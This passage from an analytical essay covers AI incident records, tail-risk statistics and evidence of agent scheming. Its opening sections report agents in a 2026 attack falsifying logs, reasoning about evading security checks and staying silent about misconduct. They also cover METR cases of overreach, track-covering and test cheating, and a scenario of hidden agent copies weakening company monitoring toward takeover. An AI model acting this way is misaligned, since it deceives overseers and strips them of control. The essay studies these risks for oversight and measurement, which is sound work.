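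About 7% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied falsified their logs, and at least 20% had shown a clear interest in doing so. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small trials and easy to recognize. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about deceiving people. They had aims their overseers would have forbidden, but unlike the patient schemer Bostrom describes, they left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could read them.

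An earlier scan for deception had missed the falsified entries, and the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI that read most of the material for them, was also the model used by about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

A conspiracy also depends on nobody reporting it. The investigators' scan of about 1,300 logs found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to the misconduct, but none did. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. An easy way to reach a person might have led some of them to report it, though nobody has tested this with these agents.

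### Will the next one be visible?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the July attack may be the last clear warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with typical misconduct six months earlier, when a single agent might alter the tests it had to pass. By July, more than 1,000 agents were working together on projects that outlasted individual agents. She writes that, compared with the earlier cases, the attack feels more than halfway to a full takeover by way of the AI company itself.

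She argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden group of copies inside the company, and she expects frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months. Such a group could bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company delegated more of its work, the group might come to control the development of future systems, while governments and armies came to depend on those systems. She says the July agents "easily could have" been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scoring program. Later groups might hide their activity better, and companies might cover up what they find.

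On this view, the record would contain the events of July 2026, then a quiet period, then something far larger. Patel's (2026) interview *Ajeya Cotra* has as its subtitle a remark that July might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

She presents her estimate of how far away a takeover is as an impression, and two cases six months apart are weak evidence of a trend. The main uncertainty is whether the July agents could have hidden from people, since they hardly tried. Investigators with full logs and several days did find the falsified entries, but they found them late, and only because they were already investigating a known attack.

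*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay on the 2026 incidents published by AI as Normal Technology, gives the most developed reply. It argues that known methods of control would have prevented the July attack. Control means security measures that restrict what agents can do, whatever their aims. The essay concedes that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, but expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace if companies invest in it and adopt the tools.

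In the threshold model, control lowers p, so fewer attempts are worth making for the AI. This is a good reason to want control, but it makes the record harder to interpret. An AI that behaves because it can't win and one that behaves because it isn't ready yet both leave a record with no attempts. Overseers could tell them apart only by knowing how strong their controls are, which they would have to test separately.

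Other evidence suggests that hidden misconduct does come to light. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, the agents actively tried to cover their tracks. These incidents don't fit Bostrom's story, which predicts increasingly cooperative behaviour before the turn. But a list of discovered incidents can't show how many agents covered their tracks successfully.

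Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the writers most convinced of the danger from AI, but they don't claim to know whether warnings will come. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that whether there will be more alarming events is not an easy call. They are more confident that people are unprepared to make full use of such events, and they compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad from an unknown poison.

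### Telling concealment from coupling

Logs from before the large event could help investigators tell whether coupling or concealment caused a gap in the record. If the cause was coupling, the logs should show agents doing ordinary work, whereas concealment might leave reasoning about overseers or preparations useful only for the later event. The timing would also differ, because a planned event should follow a gain in the AI's abilities or a lapse in oversight and need not begin with a fault.

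This test works only while agents write down their reasoning. AI as Normal Technology notes the fear among AI safety researchers that agents will learn to reason covertly. If they do, an absence of written plans would be little evidence that they have no hidden aims.

Behaviour that changes when agents believe nobody is watching would be more direct evidence. Researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring, keeping the tasks the same because tests and real work differ in many other ways. Coupling alone gives no reason for the failure rate to differ. Suppose agents misbehave in five of 2,000 runs, half of them without signs of monitoring, and all five cases fall in that half. If monitoring made no difference, that would happen only about one time in 32. However, a model that recognizes tests may realize that it is still being watched.

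Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run such a comparison on the main model in the July attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Their agreement also didn't cover whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators with access to the models and their training data to answer that question after serious incidents.

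Audits can show whether the middle of the record is really empty. If they keep finding unreported middle-sized incidents, the gap is at least partly due to concealment or neglect. Comparing two independent audits gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose one finds 40 unreported incidents, the other finds 30, and ten appear on both lists. The second audit found a quarter of the incidents on the first list, so it probably found about a quarter of all unreported incidents. That makes the total about 120, of which 60 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because a well-hidden incident is likely to escape both audits. Audits also find only what has already happened, so they can't detect an AI that has done nothing wrong because it is still waiting.

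## What can the record of AI incidents tell us about the tail?

Public records list thousands of AI incidents, but nobody designed them to measure how large the incidents were. The four most important records each count something different.

### What each record counts

TIME's Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review the submissions and number the incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. In one, a scammer used a fake image of a missing puppy to get a couple to pay a vet's bill. In another, an earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in 2023.

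The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores incidents from this database and does not collect its own. In November 2026 it covered 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model reads the reports and rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss. The scale, from the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

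The largest record is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Its software scans the news for "incidents", in which an AI system has done harm, and "hazards", in which one plausibly could. The monitor records the type of harm but gives no severity score. Six of the 17 newest entries at the time were hazards, including a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

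METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is the smallest and the most relevant to loss of control. It began with a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By June 2026 the list had 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and run from staying within the task to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review.

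### Why the lists don't form a curve

The scores are ordinal, so they rank incidents without giving the distance between ranks. Suppose incidents at level 4 or above are a tenth as common as those at level 3 or above. The tail exponent α is 2 if level 4 starts at ten times the size where level 3 starts, and 1.5 if it starts at a hundred times that size. Out of 1,000 incidents at level 3 or above, we would expect 0.1 to be at least 10,000 times the level 3 minimum if α is 2, and ten if α is 1.5.

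A single level can also hide a large gap in severity. On a related scale that MIT FutureTech gave to experts, level 5 covers losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Some older labels in the AI Incident Database mix harm with near misses, since "severe" includes cases in which a few people died or nearly died.

People also disagree about the scores. In a pilot reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well, but that is a low standard. Language models can also bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which would hide the extremes.

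Press coverage distorts the sizes further. Suppose losses follow a power law with an exponent of 2, and journalists report 1% of incidents that cost $10,000, 10% of those that cost $1 million and all of those that cost $100 million or more. If coverage rises smoothly between these points, the published losses below $100 million follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. A critical branching process also produces an exponent of 1.5, so an analyst could mistake the effect of selective reporting for evidence of one.

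Editors decide what to look for and what counts as one incident. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched local coverage there and worked backwards. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched. The editors counted two scams that used fake images of missing dogs as separate entries, but an investment scam network spread over 15,500 web domains as one.

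Growth in the use of AI makes trends hard to interpret. Booth reports that the number of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high scores for several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This increase could reflect a heavier tail, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Nobody has a reliable count of AI use from which to calculate an incident rate.

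Most entries also have little to do with cascades. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the incidents were intentional, and the largest category is malicious actors, mostly fraudsters. The size of a fraud depends on how many people the fraudster reaches and how much money those people have. Only 11 of the 148 new entries fall in Atherton's group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

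Duplicates and omissions are harder to correct. On 10 November the OECD's monitor added an entry about a planned Australian regulator and classed it as an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. If the breach already had its own entry, the monitor now counts it twice. The total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September and about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September.

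Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before an AI system was released, though the July attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. Twenty-one of METR's 44 cases come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, so the list partly reflects how much companies disclose. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting cases. The four companies could withdraw from the pilot without public notice. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

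Comparing two lists can show how many incidents both missed, but only if the lists are independent. The MIT tracker and the AI Incident Database contain the same incidents, and the OECD's list also depends on the press. An incident that no journalist heard of would usually be missing from all three.

### How often chance leaves a gap

Even a perfect record could have a gap between its largest incidents by chance. Suppose the exceedance curve falls as size to the power −a, where a is α − 1, with no cutoff. If the second-largest incident has size y, the largest is a draw from the same distribution above y, so the chance that it is at least r times as large is r^(−a).

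| Tail exponent α | a | Largest at least 10 times the second | Largest at least 100 times the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3% | 0.1% |

A list of 10,000 incidents is as likely to have such a gap as a list of 100, because a longer list tends to raise the sizes of the largest and second-largest incidents by the same factor. If α = 1.5, the largest incident would have to be 400 times the size of the second-largest before the probability of a gap that large arising by chance fell to one in 20. If α = 2, it would have to be 20 times the size.

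Tenfold gaps can also occur lower in the list, with probability 10^(−2a) between the second- and third-largest incidents and 10^(−3a) between the third and fourth. The gaps are independent, so with α = 1.5 there is a 41% chance of at least one tenfold gap somewhere in the list. An investigator who measured severity on three unrelated scales and compared only the top two incidents on each would have a 68% chance of finding a tenfold gap on at least one.

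### Testing for dragon kings

Statistical tests can help determine whether the largest events are too large for the distribution that fits the others. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) compares several. Most first take logarithms, which turn a power law into an exponential distribution, and then divide the suspected outliers by the total of the remaining values. A ratio much higher than those usually found in simulated data is evidence of a dragon king.

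A test that compares the largest event only with the next largest can miss an outlier when both are outliers. An earlier study used this kind of test on the stock market crash of October 1987. The next-largest daily fall, in October 1989, was nearly as large, so the test did not identify the crash as an outlier. Wheatley and Sornette tested the six largest falls together and classed all six as outliers.

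Outlier tests also often flag outliers where there are none. In one of their simulations, 30 values came from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the test assumed, and none was a true outlier. A test that should raise a false alarm 10% of the time did so 30% to 50% of the time. Checking the assumed distribution would have missed the problem about half the time.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, applied such tests to 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. Each had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. They measured severity mainly by cost in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Because they knew how many reactors were running each year, they could also calculate how often accidents happened. In 2014, accidents costing at least $20 million occurred at a rate of about two or three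 a year for every 1,000 reactors.

The costs of nuclear accidents changed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Among accidents above $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier, with an exponent of about 1.55. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems may suppress small accidents but make extreme ones larger. They also think the industry began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved.

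The 2011 Fukushima accident accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost. It cost five or six times as much as Chernobyl, and with an exponent of 1.55, a lead that large arises by chance about four times in ten. Wheatley and colleagues tested the three costliest accidents together and found that a single power law would give results at least as extreme about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.1).

Wheatley and colleagues' best evidence for dragon kings comes from the amount of radiation released. On the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, each step means ten times as much radiation. Scores from 2 to 5 fit a power law, but no accidents scored between 5 and 7, and four (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) scored between 7 and 8. A test comparing a single power law with one that had an extra cluster at the top gave a p-value of 0.04. They proposed that an accident becomes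 uncontrollable beyond a threshold.

That result rests on 15 accidents. Under the single law they fitted, a hundredfold gap would appear somewhere near the top of the list about four times in ten. It would have four accidents above it less than 1% of the time, so the cluster is more surprising than the gap. But they chose a test for clusters after seeing one. Wheatley and Sornette report a p-value of 0.01 for what appears to be the same fit, and 0.06 with 20 accidents instead of 15. Their tests of the radiation data gave p-values from 0.01 to more than 0.8. They explain that the other tests are weak at detecting clusters, which is true. But Sornette also introduced the idea of dragon kings, so independent researchers should repeat the analysis.

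Three Mile Island is one of the four extreme accidents by radiation but not one of the three by cost. Fukushima did about 60 times as much damage as Three Mile Island but released less radiation.

Some nuclear experts reject this kind of analysis because engineers change reactors after each accident, so the next one happens in a different system. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of companies that also learn from experience. This reply is weaker for AI, because models change much faster than reactors.

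The nuclear industry also has an ordinal scale, from 1 to 7. Wheatley and colleagues found that levels 3 and 4 did not differ clearly in cost, and that Fukushima, which officially scored the maximum of 7, would need a score between 10 and 11 to fit the trend of the other accidents. A catastrophic AI incident could likewise share a score of 5 with events a hundredth of its size.

Even when costs are measured in dollars, the forecasts depend on a maximum cost that nobody has observed. The expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if no nuclear accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much.

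### How much should a gap change anyone's mind?

Suppose an analyst wants to know what caused the largest AI incident in a record. Before looking at the sizes, she assigns a probability of 50% to a cascade, 30% to a common-cause failure and 20% to an AI that concealed its aims. She then checks whether the largest incident is at least ten times the size of the second largest.

She guesses how often each cause leaves such a gap. She chooses 40% for cascades, because critical ones leave a gap only by chance while supercritical ones usually leave one. She chooses 60% for common-cause failures, since the gap depends on how concentrated the market is, and 70% for concealment, since rash agents may leave middle-sized failures. She then multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what she sees under that cause and rescales the total to 100%, which gives these results.

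| Cause of the largest incident | Starting probability | Chance of a gap | After seeing a gap | After seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 50% | 40% | 38% | 62.5% |
| Common-cause failure | 30% | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Concealment | 20% | 70% | 27% | 12.5% |

No probability changes by more than 13 percentage points, and a cascade remains the most likely cause whether or not the record shows a gap. A real record would change the probabilities less. If unreported incidents and poor scoring make the record wrong about the gap a quarter of the time, seeing a gap raises the probability of concealment only from 20% to 24%, and seeing none lowers it to 16%.

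She would learn much more by investigating the incident. If investigators identify the true cause 80% of the time and name each of the other two 10% of the time, a finding of common-cause failure raises the probability of that cause from 30% to 77%. A finding of concealment raises its probability from 20% to 67%, and a finding of a cascade from 50% to 89%.

Concealment weakens this evidence, because an AI that hides its aims may also mislead the investigators. Suppose they recognise concealment only 40% of the time and otherwise blame a cascade. When they report a cascade, the probability of concealment is 22%, slightly higher than before the investigation.

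No agent in METR's 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But the list would probably omit any case in which an agent did erase the evidence, so logs that the AI cannot alter would help.

Recording the cause of every incident would also make the data on incident sizes more useful. Suppose a record has 1,000 frauds that cost between $10,000 and $1 million each and one cascade among agents that cost $100 million. The gap between the frauds and the cascade only reflects their different causes. A gap in a list of cascades alone would be a reason to check whether the branching ratio is above one.

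### What the records would need

Companies would have to supply most of the missing data, because outsiders cannot see which agent acted on which message.

| Data for each incident | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Money lost, people affected and agents involved, as numbers with ranges | An exceedance curve on each scale |
| All incidents above a fixed size, including those in testing | Removing the effect of press coverage |
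| The number of agents running and the links between them | Rates, and an estimate of the cutoff |
| Which failure triggered which, with times | The branching ratio and the size of each cascade |
| The models, versions and suppliers involved | Finding common-cause failures |
| Full logs, the agents' written reasoning and the safeguards in place | Checking for concealment |
| One identifier shared by all databases | Removing duplicates |

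METR has proposed part of this. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Investigators would ask which models were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether copies colluded. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but METR suggests a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

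About 100 incidents of one kind above a fixed minimum size would be enough to estimate a tail exponent near 2 to within about 0.1. Carreras and colleagues had 102 blackouts above their minimum size for the Western grid after 22 years of compulsory reporting. AI incidents may accumulate faster, but AI systems also change faster, so incidents from several years might not follow the same distribution. Detecting a gap takes longer because it depends on the few largest incidents.

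A reporting threshold based only on money lost might leave out incidents like the July attack. Companies could instead report any incident that passes a threshold on at least one of several scales. Analysts could then fit each scale separately, using only the incidents above that scale's threshold.
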